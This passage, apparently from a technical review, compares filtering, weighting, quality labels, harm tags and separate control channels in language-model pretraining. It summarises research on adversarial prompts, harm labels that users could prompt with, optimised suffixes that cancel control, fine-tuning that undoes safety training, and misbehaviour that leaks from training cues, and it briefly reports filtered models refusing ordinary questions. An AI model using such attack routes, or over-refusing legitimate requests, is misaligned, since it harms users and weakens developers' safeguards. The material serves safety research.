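| Reward weighting | $\sum_i \exp(R(x^i)/\beta)\,\log p(x^i \mid x^{<i})$ |

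The filtered runs repeated the remaining documents until they had trained on as many tokens as the other runs. In conditioning, $c^i$ is a token that marks the segment as good or bad. Korbak and colleagues found that marking each segment with its own token worked much better than using one token for the whole document.

Unlikelihood training makes each token of a bad segment less probable. The term for a token is −0.69 when the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and approaches zero as the probability falls. The method also penalises harmless words in a bad sentence. The fifth method, advantage weighting, replaces the score in the reward-weighting formula with the score minus the model's own estimate of it.

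The scorers were simpler than today's judge models. A small classifier trained on online comments rated toxicity, a combination of fixed patterns and automatic name recognition found personal information, and a rule-based program checked the Python. The same tools scored the trained models' output, so a model that had learned to produce faults the tools missed would also have scored well.

Conditioning reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method at avoiding unwanted output on all three tasks, and it produced the fewest PEP8 violations. However, it reduced capability more than any other method on the personal information and PEP8 tasks. Korbak and colleagues measured capability by how far a model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much stronger model, although they note that this measure favours plain training. Conditioning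 offered a good compromise between capability and avoiding unwanted output on all three tasks, and it roughly matched plain training on a test of predicting the last word of a passage and on language-understanding tests after fine-tuning.

The exception was HumanEval, where every method did worse than plain training, except that filtering matched it when a model had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditioning did no better than filtering or either kind of weighting. This matters for Introspective Training (IXT) because HumanEval is the only benchmark both projects used. But PEP8 mainly concerns layout and naming, so labels based on it contain little information about whether a program works.

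Reward weighting and advantage weighting reduced unwanted output only slightly. For reward weighting, the reported settings may explain this. Toxicity scores ran from −1 to 0 with $\beta = 1$, so a sentence rated certainly toxic still counted 37% as much as a clean one. For personal information, $\beta$ was 10 and the score was minus the number of items per character. A 100-character sentence containing one email address would therefore have a weight of 0.999, which is almost the same as in plain training. The result is therefore weak evidence against weighting in general. However, Korbak and colleagues chose $\beta$ by comparing several configurations, so stronger weighting may have caused other problems.

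### Adversarial prompts and late feedback

Korbak and colleagues also used the language model InstructGPT to write prompts intended to provoke bad output. In each of ten rounds, they gave it examples of the most effective prompts so far and had it write new ones. Conditioning and filtering were the most robust to these prompts overall. On toxicity and personal information, the conditioned model's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than the plain model's. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method for toxicity but the least robust for personal information.

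No method stopped the attacks, and scores were still rising in the tenth round. Some severe failures also don't show up in the averages. For personal information, the most effective prompt against the conditioned model was a list of email addresses, which led to a score of 0.058, compared with 0.036 for the most effective prompt against the plain model.

In the last experiment, feedback began only after plain training on 50% or 90% of the tokens. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with conditioning throughout, 0.0018 with feedback only in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback only in the last tenth. Results for toxicity were similar.

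Part of this gap may come from how the late runs began. A model that started conditioning late had never seen the good and bad tokens, and both its abilities and its scores got worse for about the first 100 million tokens, roughly a third of the shorter run. IXT avoids this problem because its labels are ordinary text.

### Training on only the best tiers

Cui and colleagues tested whether discarding the weaker documents would work as well as labelling them. They continued training their 7.5-billion-parameter model separately on three subsets of Crane Math: documents labelled [high], documents with either of the top two labels, and documents with any of the top three. Each run made one, two, four or eight passes through its data.

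When models were trained on [high] documents alone, scores on GSM8K and MATH began to fall beyond about $10^{21}$ FLOPs. Cui and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model learns its particular training documents too closely. With two or three tiers, both scores kept rising, and the benefit of including lower tiers grew with compute.

The compute figure gives a rough idea of how much repetition this took. For this model, $10^{21}$ FLOPs is about 22 billion training tokens. Since no run made more than eight passes, the top tier must contain almost half of Crane Math's 5.9 billion tokens, or about 30% if the total includes all of the judge's parameters. The decline therefore probably came between the fourth and eighth passes. Until then, the strictest selection had not hurt the model, although it did worse than the broader ones.

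All three runs used labels, so the experiment does not compare labels with ordinary filtering. The run on only [high] documents comes closest to filtering, because every document had the same label and the label therefore carried no information about quality. But a sensible filter would have a lower threshold, and no run used the top two or three tiers without labels.

The experiment also left out documents labelled [medium-low] and [low] from every run. Cui and colleagues conclude that labelling the full range of quality is better than filtering, but they show only that [medium] and [medium-high] documents are worth keeping. That result is consistent with using a filter to remove the two lowest tiers. The experiment did not test whether a model benefits from training on poor text that is labelled as poor.

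### What classifier filtering improves

Much current filtering uses a classifier instead of a judge. The developer picks a small set of trusted text, trains a classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that look most like the trusted set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) examined this method at Apple in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They trained models with 350 million parameters on selections from a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens.

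Stricter filtering usually raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Surprisingly, it often did not make the same models better at predicting the trusted text. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the trusted text fell at first and then rose. For two of the trusted sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering.

The formula for an ideal classifier explains this. If $p_T(x)$ is the probability of a document in the trusted set and $p_W(x)$ its probability on the web, the score is

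$$s(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_T(x) + p_W(x)}$$

The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose worked solutions make up 10% of the trusted set and 5% of the web, while definitions make up 4% and 0.4%. The ratios are 2 and 10, so definitions rank higher even though they are less common in the trusted set. A strict filter therefore selects text that is unusual for the web and leaves out trusted text that resembles ordinary pages. Nait Saada and colleagues found that those ordinary-looking parts of the trusted set were less similar to the benchmark, so leaving them out did little harm to the benchmark score.

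They also tested whether the classifier's score really measures quality. They argue that a model trained on cleaner data should predict even the dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data does. This mostly held when they made data dirty by shuffling the words in some documents. It did not hold for the classifier's scores, which they consider closer to a measure of style or subject. If a developer converted such scores into labels, [high] would probably also reflect style or subject more than quality. Cui and colleagues report no equivalent test for their judge's labels.

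In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues started with a large "high-quality" set, the best 20% of a web corpus according to an earlier classifier. They compared training directly on this set with using it to filter the same corpus down to its top 1%. The filtered data gave an accuracy of 53.8%, against 50.1% for the set itself. Since both came from the same corpus, the experiment compared a loose filter with a much stricter one.

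This strict filter had far more data to select from than the Crane Math filter, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. One per cent of 32 trillion tokens is 320 billion, and Nait Saada and colleagues never repeated a document. Cui and colleagues selected from 5.9 billion tokens and had to repeat what was left. Nait Saada and colleagues still advise using filters to remove bad data at scale rather than to isolate a tiny "golden" subset, because small sets lack diversity.

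### Selection with a language model's scores

Filtering with a language model's scores has stronger support. *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Ask-LLM, in which a model is asked whether a text contains useful information for pretraining and given "yes" and "no" as possible answers. The score is the probability the model gives to "yes", so the model does not have to write anything.

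They applied it to C4, a web corpus of 184 billion tokens, and trained every model on 524 billion tokens in total. The table shows results for 800-million-parameter models trained after each method kept 10% of the corpus. The second column gives the size of a model that would do equally well if trained on all of C4.

| Training data | Equivalent model size | MMLU | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
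| All of C4 | 800 million | 40.7 | 73.0 |
| Random 10% | 713 million | 41.8 | 71.5 |
| 10% with the lowest perplexity | 301 million | 36.8 | 60.9 |
| 10% chosen by a classifier | 797 million | 40.5 | 65.4 |
| 10% chosen by Ask-LLM | 1.5 billion | 44.2 | 78.2 |

Ask-LLM clearly did best, although on two standard tests of language understanding it only matched training on all of C4. In another run, which kept 60% of the corpus, the model reached the full-data result up to 70% faster, depending on the benchmark.

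The models trained on the 10% selections saw their data about 28 times, far more often than in the Crane Math runs, with no sign of a similar collapse. Even the model trained on the random sample lost little performance. One likely reason is that these were T5 models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden stretches of text, so each pass gives them a different task. They were also much smaller, with less capacity to memorise documents. Most current language models predict the next token, so they may tolerate less repetition. Sachdeva and colleagues did not test such models, but they report that Google used a variant of Ask-LLM to give low-quality text less weight when pretraining its Gemma 3 models.

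The reported figures are 10 accelerator-hours to score C4 with a medium-sized judge and 24 to train the model. Filtering cuts training time by a cautiously estimated 44%, which brings the total, including scoring, to 23.4 hours. It therefore saves almost nothing on a single run, but each further run that reuses the scores saves over 10 hours.

Some of their observations apply to labels too. They found that language models were poorly calibrated when asked for numerical scores or ratings on a scale, unless the prompt gave detailed criteria for each case. The IXT rubric lacks such detail. A developer could instead divide the "yes" probabilities into five groups of chosen sizes and use the groups as labels, which would also make annotation faster.

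Different Ask-LLM judges often disagreed about individual documents, with a rank correlation of at most 0.42 between any two judges, but the models trained on the data they selected were similarly good. Filtering can work despite such disagreement if enough of the remaining data is good, but the disagreement may do more harm when documents are labelled instead.

### A matched comparison from robotics

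*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) directly compares filtering, weighting and conditioning in robotics. The study used three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers pretrained each model on 5,000 simulated demonstrations by human operators, fine-tuned it on 354 more, and tested it on 24 tasks. The demonstrations and the number of training steps were the same for every method.

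Yan and colleagues scored the demonstrations with a formula instead of a judge model. The formula used the position of every object, recorded by the simulator, to calculate how steadily each demonstration moved towards its goal. For conditioning, they divided the demonstrations into five equal groups and added a tag from 1 to 5 to the instruction. They normally used tag 5 in fine-tuning and testing. For filtering, they kept the better half of the demonstrations and repeated it, and for weighting, they gave more influence to the moments with the most progress.

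With one tag for each demonstration and their preferred measure of progress, conditioning raised the success rate of all three models:

| Model | Plain imitation | Conditioning | Relative gain | Change when a plain model gets the tag 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 1% | −0.3 points |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 74% | +0.8 points |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 8% | +1.8 points |

The last column shows a type of control that the IXT experiments lack. Yan and colleagues took models pretrained without tags and added the same tag to every fine-tuning example and every test. That tag contains no information about quality, but it accounted for 1.8 of the 2.1 points X-VLA gained from conditioning. Most of SmolVLA's gain, however, seems to depend on having seen the quality tags in pretraining.

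The best method varied by model. Conditioning was best for SmolVLA. For π0.5, conditioning and weighting performed about equally well, and both beat filtering. For X-VLA, filtering beat conditioning in all four comparisons, which covered two measures of progress and two lengths of labelled segment. Selecting the better half of the demonstrations for X-VLA also beat selecting a random half by 5.8 points, so the benefit of filtering did not come simply from using less data.

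These differences are uncertain. Yan and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three random seeds per model, and conditioning beat plain imitation in six of nine cases and tied in one. SmolVLA's average gain fell from 74% to 23% in these repeats, with a standard deviation of 45. In a test on a real robot, conditioning succeeded in 32.5% of 240 trials and plain imitation in 31.7%, a difference of two trials.

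The best length for a labelled segment also depended on the method. Conditioning usually worked better with one tag per demonstration, while filtering usually worked better when it selected short stretches. Korbak and colleagues found the opposite for conditioning on text, where labelling each sentence worked better than labelling whole documents. An insult is confined to a sentence, but the skill of a demonstration or the clarity of an explanation may show only over a longer stretch.

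### Judging and rewriting during training

Filtering, weighting and labelling all leave the wording of the documents unchanged. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, instead use a strong model to provide better text as training proceeds. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, splits a document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. It then collects several possible continuations:

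- the original text
- a rewritten version by a strong model
- up to 16 continuations by the model in training

A judge scores the candidate texts for quality, safety or factual accuracy. In most of the experiments, training then makes the model more likely to produce the best candidate and less likely to produce the worst. Early in training, the original or rewritten text usually scores highest. As the model improves, its own continuations score highest more often.

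In most of their experiments, Tan and colleagues continued training a model with 1.4 billion parameters. After Self-Improving Pretraining for quality, GPT-OSS-120B preferred the model's text to the original model's 86% of the time, compared with 49% after further plain training. GPT-OSS-120B was also the judge during training, so part of this gain may reflect its preferences. The average score on eight standard benchmarks, which depends less on the judge, was 50.8 after Self-Improving Pretraining and 46.8 after plain training.

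Filtering had much less effect in the same project. Tan and colleagues continued plain training on RedPajama, a web-based corpus, and on SlimPajama, a more strictly filtered version. SlimPajama gave a slightly higher safety score, 77.0 against 75.5, but a lower benchmark average, 46.8 against 47.9. Self-Improving Pretraining for safety reached 91.1 on safety and 49.1 on the benchmarks.

They also trained models from scratch with safety as the goal, which separates the effect of rewriting from that of judging. The quality column shows how often the evaluator preferred a model's text to that of the fully pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter model:

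| Text the model learned from | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.3% | 85.2 |
| Rewritten text | 1.6% | 96.7 |
| The better of the original and the rewrite | 5.3% | 96.4 |
| The better of the model's own text and the rewrite | 32.4% | 97.5 |

Rewriting alone provided almost all of the safety gain but hardly improved quality. Quality improved greatly only when the judge could also choose the model's own text. When the model learned from its own text without a judge, it ended up producing meaningless sequences of words and symbols.

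Rewriting also trains a model to recover from a poor prompt without a label, because the training text includes bad openings followed by good text.

This requires far more judging. Scoring 16 continuations in pairs takes 120 comparisons for every 128 tokens, or almost one comparison per token of training text. The main quality run had 2,000 steps with 256 openings each, or about 61 million comparisons. Tan and colleagues tried comparing all candidates with a single reference continuation to save compute, but the results got worse. A judge with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, performed nearly as well as the much larger one.

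| Approach | Work for the judge | Change to training | Needed at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | One assessment per document | Fewer documents, possibly repeated | Nothing |
| Weighting | One assessment per document | Some documents count more | Nothing |
| Labels | One assessment per document | A prefix on each document | A suitable label |
| Self-Improving Pretraining | Up to 120 comparisons per 128 tokens | The model also writes continuations to compare | Nothing |

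The judge's scores for a fixed corpus can also be reused for the next model, while its judgements of a model's own continuations apply only to that model. Tan and colleagues did not compare their method with quality labels or match the total compute of the plain baseline.

### When each approach has the better case

Filtering is the best choice when there is plenty of data. If a corpus has $P$ tokens, the filter keeps a share $k$, and training uses $T$ tokens, the number of passes through the remaining data is

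$$\frac{T}{kP}$$

FineWeb-Edu's threshold leaves about 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A developer who trains on 1 trillion tokens can apply that filter without repeating any data, but training on 10 trillion would take almost eight passes over the filtered data. Filtering also suits models for the general public, because users' prompts will not include a label unless the developer adds one automatically.

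The case for labels is stronger when the corpus is small and fixed, as in mathematics or code, and strict filtering would mean training on the same documents many times. The developer also needs scores that are reliable at every level and control over the prompt.

Weighting is a reasonable compromise when scores are uncertain, since a document with a wrong score still contributes something. It needs no label when the model is used, but there is less evidence for it than for filtering. It also combines easily with labels. Cui and colleagues' results with labels on Dolmino include a form of weighting by source, because the researchers cut Common Crawl's share of the mixture from 21.5% to 7.5%.

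Rewriting makes most sense when documents have useful content in a poor or unsafe form and a much stronger model is available. Judging a model's own continuations is harder to justify for a large model, because it takes extra compute in every run. Offline rewriting takes less compute and works together with labels, as Crane Math and SwallowCode both consist of text that a language model had already rewritten.

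A developer could also use one set of scores to remove the worst documents and label the rest. This would avoid using training compute on garbled pages, and the remaining labelled documents would still vary in quality. The three-tier run on Crane Math was a version of this and did better than the narrower selections.

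## Labels for harmful text and for later control

Cui and colleagues use labels to get better mathematics and code, but labels can also be used for safety. A developer can leave harmful text in the training data and mark it, so that the model learns what such text looks like without producing it by default. Korbak and colleagues' good and bad tokens were an early version of this idea.

The argument for keeping harmful text is that a model needs to know about harm to avoid it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models pretrained with more toxic text classified toxicity better, and their internal features for toxicity were less entangled with other features. These models wrote more toxic text at first, but later training removed this tendency more easily. Too much toxic text, however, could make a model harder to steer.

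### A tag for unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of a harm label in pretraining. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, mostly on educational web pages, and combined a tag for unsafe text with several kinds of rewritten data.

Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and give a short reason for each score. A page gets the highest level that any part of it reaches, so one violent threat can give a long, otherwise harmless page a high score. Mild swearing counts as level 1, a brief mention of weapons or crime as level 3, and hate speech or instructions for illegal acts as level 5. Two cheaper models then scored the whole corpus, and each page received the higher of the two scores. This catches more unsafe pages but also produces more false alarms. One model they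 tried as a judge gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

Unlike a quality label, the tag does not go in front of the document. A program inserts it at random positions throughout an unsafe passage, equal to 5% of the passage's length, and never inserts it in safe text. The model therefore learns to predict the tag from the text around it. If it learns this perfectly, then before any tag has appeared, the probability that the next token is the tag is

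$$P(\text{tag} \mid h) = 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the text so far. A tag probability of 4% would mean that the model considers the text 80% likely to be unsafe. The tag works as a built-in detector, whereas a quality label works as a request.

Safe Beam Search uses this detector while the model generates text. Ordinary beam search keeps several candidate texts and extends each by one token at a time. The safe version also checks how probable the tag is after each extension. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability, then keeps the most likely of the rest. For example, with eight extended candidates and room for two, it drops the four with the highest tag probability and keeps the two most likely texts of the remaining four.

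Placing tags at random may cause a problem in long answers. Unsafe training text is full of tags, so a perfect learner would treat their absence as evidence that a text is safe. Suppose each position in unsafe text has a 5% chance of a tag, and the content of a 100-token passage makes it 99% likely to be unsafe. Only about 0.6% of unsafe passages that long would have no tag, so if this one had none, the learner's estimate that it is unsafe would fall from 99% to about 37%. A real model may not behave this way, but the method should be tested on long outputs.

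### What the tag added

Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. They measured it after safety training followed by a round of ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, because such fine-tuning often undoes safety training. Each row below from the third onwards adds something to the row above:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
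| Everything, unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on pages scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |
| Plus the tag and Safe Beam Search | About 8% |

Removing the unsafe pages made the model slightly less safe, which Maini and colleagues attribute to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. The rewritten data cut the rate by 24 points, compared with 12 for the tag, but the tag and search together removed more than half of what was left. General ability hardly changed. The average score on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8 with unmodified data and 42.9 with all the rewritten data.

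The last row combines a change in training with a change in decoding, so the table does not show how much the tag would help with ordinary decoding. It also does not show how the tag would work without the rewritten data, although using the tag alone is cheaper for a developer who already has harm scores.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only in fine-tuning, and the attack success rate was about 30%. They conclude that the tag has to be present from pretraining. However, they say the model in that comparison had standard pretraining, so it probably lacked the rewritten data too. In that case, the 22-point gap would overstate how much the timing of the tag matters.

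In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of timing better. They trained models on safe pages alone, then introduced the tag and rewritten data after 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, or never. With Safe Beam Search, the earliest start gave the safest models. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were safest, and the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe. An early start also made safe and harmful text easier to separate in the model's internal state, especially with the tag. A developer who plans to use the tag in decoding therefore has good reason to include it from the first step.

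### The case for removal

A model pretrained on labelled harmful text still learns harmful capabilities from it, and anyone who controls the prefix can prompt the model with the label for harmful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it, because attackers can recover it with clever prompts or a little fine-tuning.

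Users could ask directly for harmful text by prompting a model with a harm label. If 1% of training documents begin with that label, Bayes' rule implies that prompting a perfect learner with it makes each of those documents 100 times as probable. Similarly, in Introspective Training (IXT), prompting the model with the [low] label produced poor mathematics.

Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for something like weapons research, while preserving biology and everything else. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and used a small classifier to mark individual medical tokens. In one version, these tokens stayed in the model's input but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank symbol replaced them. Marking individual tokens preserves the rest of a page that mentions a disease only in passing.

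With the blank symbol, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With whole documents removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Compute for such models grows roughly with the square of their size, so the largest model took about 870 times as much as the smallest. The figure of 7,000 is outside that range and was therefore probably extrapolated, but the advantage over document removal is still large. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

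Removal also made medical knowledge harder to restore than unlearning, a procedure meant to erase what a model has already learned. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. The model trained with blank symbols needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning.

### Why the two sets of results differ

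Maini and colleagues found that models trained without unsafe data handled harmful requests worse. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine. After they trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, the model trained with blank symbols refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary ones.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that medicine has its own vocabulary, so a model that never learned it can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Toxic writing mostly uses common words in a harmful way, so a model needs examples to recognise it. Their filtered models were also bad at telling neurology from infectious disease, which fits this explanation because both fields were equally unfamiliar.

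The amount of text removed at a time may also matter. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Maini and colleagues also removed whole pages from the training data for their safe-only model, including history pages that mention a crime and probably many pages flagged by mistake.

The evidence therefore supports removing documents that teach specialised knowledge the model should not have, and labelling documents that show ways of writing or behaving it should recognise and avoid. It is less clear how to treat dual-use knowledge. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering suits it poorly, and suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. They also warn that larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples a filter misses, or from documents supplied in a prompt.

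Labels can still help when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can add the safe label, delete other labels from users' prompts and stop the model from generating the harm tag. The developer can't enforce any of this after publishing the model's parameters, because users can choose any label or fine-tune the model.

Adding good examples may achieve more than either approach. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action for an AI system. The plain model chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%, while adding synthetic stories of well-behaved AI systems lowered it to 9%. These stories made up about 1% of the data. They covered the same situations as the test questions, but the rates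 were similar on questions without matching stories, at 40%, 22% and 6%. The largest gains in *Safety Pretraining* also came from added text.

### How well a label contains behaviour

A model may show the behaviour associated with a harmful label even if nobody requests that label. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, studied this with a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary, then trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode named by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice about money, health and extreme sports, with an instruction that placed it in this mode.

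Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time. A model fine-tuned with the same instruction but not trained on the documents did so 49% of the time. On broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over.

However, prompts that resembled the fine-tuning instruction brought back some of the misbehaviour even without the token. The method also gave less consistent results with models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. A simpler method was better at containing the risky advice. During fine-tuning, it adds an instruction that openly asks for harmful advice, and it leaves that instruction out when the model is used.

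*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that this simpler method can leak too. When a prompt contains a cue from training, such as a code template or a role-play instruction, the model shows the same broad misbehaviour as before. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the misbehaviour in one model from 18.4% to 3.1% of answers. These experiments used fine-tuning, so the leakage from labels learned in pretraining may be greater or smaller. They suggest that a model learns only roughly which situations call for a behaviour, and that safety tests should include text that resembles the label as well as the label itself.

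### A control channel outside the text

Another weakness of a text prefix, whether it labels quality or harm, is that it is part of the same sequence as the prompt, so the model can give later text more weight than the label. A long, clumsy prompt may lead the model to write worse text despite a [high] label, and an attacker can append text designed to cancel a developer's instruction.

Castillo and colleagues address this by moving the control signal out of the text. In their model, an encoder reads a list of features that describe the next segment of about 256 tokens, and a decoder writes the text. The decoder can read the encoder's output at every step, but nothing in the text can change that output.

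The features are patterns that software identifies in the internal activity of a separate language model. Castillo and colleagues group the useful ones into 844 units, each with a short description. The encoder receives a sample of the units that are active in a segment and some inactive ones. Dozens of features per segment carry far more information than one quality label per document, so the decoder is much more likely to learn to use them.

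To strengthen this reliance on the features, Castillo and colleagues cut the training documents at 15% of segment boundaries and joined each beginning to the continuation of another document. At those points the earlier text is little help in predicting what follows, but the features are still correct.

Their controlled comparison used a model with 412 million parameters and a standard decoder-only model with 399 million, trained on the same data with the same recipe. They asked each model to bring a given concept, such as loans and mortgages, into answers on unrelated questions. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on three criteria:

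| Method of control | Concept present | Follows the instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel | 1.51 | 1.53 | 0.85 |
| Standard model, request in the prompt | 0.76 | 1.60 | 0.89 |
| Standard model, fine-tuned for each concept | 0.93 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| Standard model, internal activity altered | 1.43 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The separate channel gave about twice as much control as a request in the prompt, with similar fluency. Changing the standard model's internal activity affected the concept almost as strongly, but made the answers unreadable.

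Castillo and colleagues then attacked the models with text and with optimised input vectors meant to suppress the concept. The separate channel's score stayed between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on the standard model ended above 0.83. Most of this gap existed before the attacks, and the standard model kept a similar share of its original score. The results from these small models are therefore clearer evidence of stronger control through the separate channel than of greater resistance to attack.

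The evidence that the separate channel resists attack is better at 3 billion parameters. For their closest comparison to a text label, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open model of similar size, to follow the same features written as a list in the prompt. When another language model searched for suffixes that would cancel the control, the separate channel kept 92% of its score and the text list kept 73%. When the attack used freely optimised input vectors, the channel kept 81%, while the text list and a second version with a plain instruction kept 33% to 42%.

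However, Pythia learned to use the text list only in fine-tuning, whereas the other model had used its channel since the start of pretraining. The 400-million-parameter control was not pretrained with text labels either. The results therefore do not separate the benefit of a protected channel from the benefit of training with features early. Pretraining a model with the same features as text prefixes would settle this.

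Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to pretrain in a single pass would take about half as much compute as the pretraining itself. They instead made almost ten passes over a smaller corpus, and they blame this repetition for their model scoring slightly lower than Pythia on benchmarks (35.0 against 38.6 on MMLU). When nobody sets the features, the model predicts them from its own text, so an attacker can influence them indirectly. An attacker who can write directly into the decoder's internal state can also weaken the control.

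A quality label could go through such a channel, where a badly written prompt could not alter it. This does not resolve Rathi and Radford's objection, though, because whoever runs the model can still select the unwanted features.

### Tags that preserve variety

Fine-tuning can also remove variety that a developer wants to keep. When a fine-tuned model writes many stories, they tend to have similar characters and settings. Springer and colleagues call this semantic mode collapse, and found that it gets worse in larger models even though larger base models produce more varied text.

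They separate what a response is about, $z$, from how the model writes it, $y$. For a prompt $x$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z R(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Fine-tuning should improve $Q$, the writing, but it also narrows $R$, the choice of subject, because its examples cover fewer subjects than the web does. The tags from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct make $z$ explicit. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the tags for each paragraph and then the paragraph. In fine-tuning, tags also precede each response, but Springer and colleagues mask them in the loss, so the model learns to follow tags without direct training on which ones to choose. At inference, the model writes its own tags, perhaps a location such as Baghdad, and then a matching response.

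To measure variety, they generated stories that begin "Once upon a time" and had a judge describe each in single words for eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name. The figures are the average entropy of those words, which is higher when the stories differ more:

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pretraining, before fine-tuning | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
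| Plain pretraining, after fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Tags in training and at use | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Tags in training only | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The tags recovered about 85% of the lost variety in the largest model, 73% in the smallest and 56% in the middle one. The same model wrote the tags and judged the stories, which may favour the method. But the tagged models also gave more varied responses to three sets of chat prompts, where Springer and colleagues measured variety with a text-embedding model. Tagging did not reduce ability much. The largest tagged model scored 36.4% on GSM8K, compared with 35.4% for the plain one.

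Two of these findings probably apply to quality labels. Adding tags only in fine-tuning recovered much less variety than adding them in pretraining, so the model has to learn them in pretraining. Most of the benefit also disappeared when the model wrote without tags. Similarly, the IXT model trained on Dolmino did no better than a plainly trained model when it was used without a label.

Springer and colleagues want the model to sample each subject as often as it occurs in pretraining, because that range is valuable. This reason does not apply to quality labels, since a model that sampled its own label would often pick [low] or [medium]. The user has to set the label instead, which could reduce variety if the best documents share a narrow style, as the [high] code in SwallowCode does. Accuracy also matters more for quality labels. An occasional wrong topic tag still leaves the model with a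 wide range of subjects, but a wrong quality label teaches it to associate [high] with poor text.

A model could be given a fixed quality label and then sample its own topic tags. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. *Beyond URLs* found that combining web addresses with quality scores gave worse results than using either alone, so adding topic tags to a quality label may not help.
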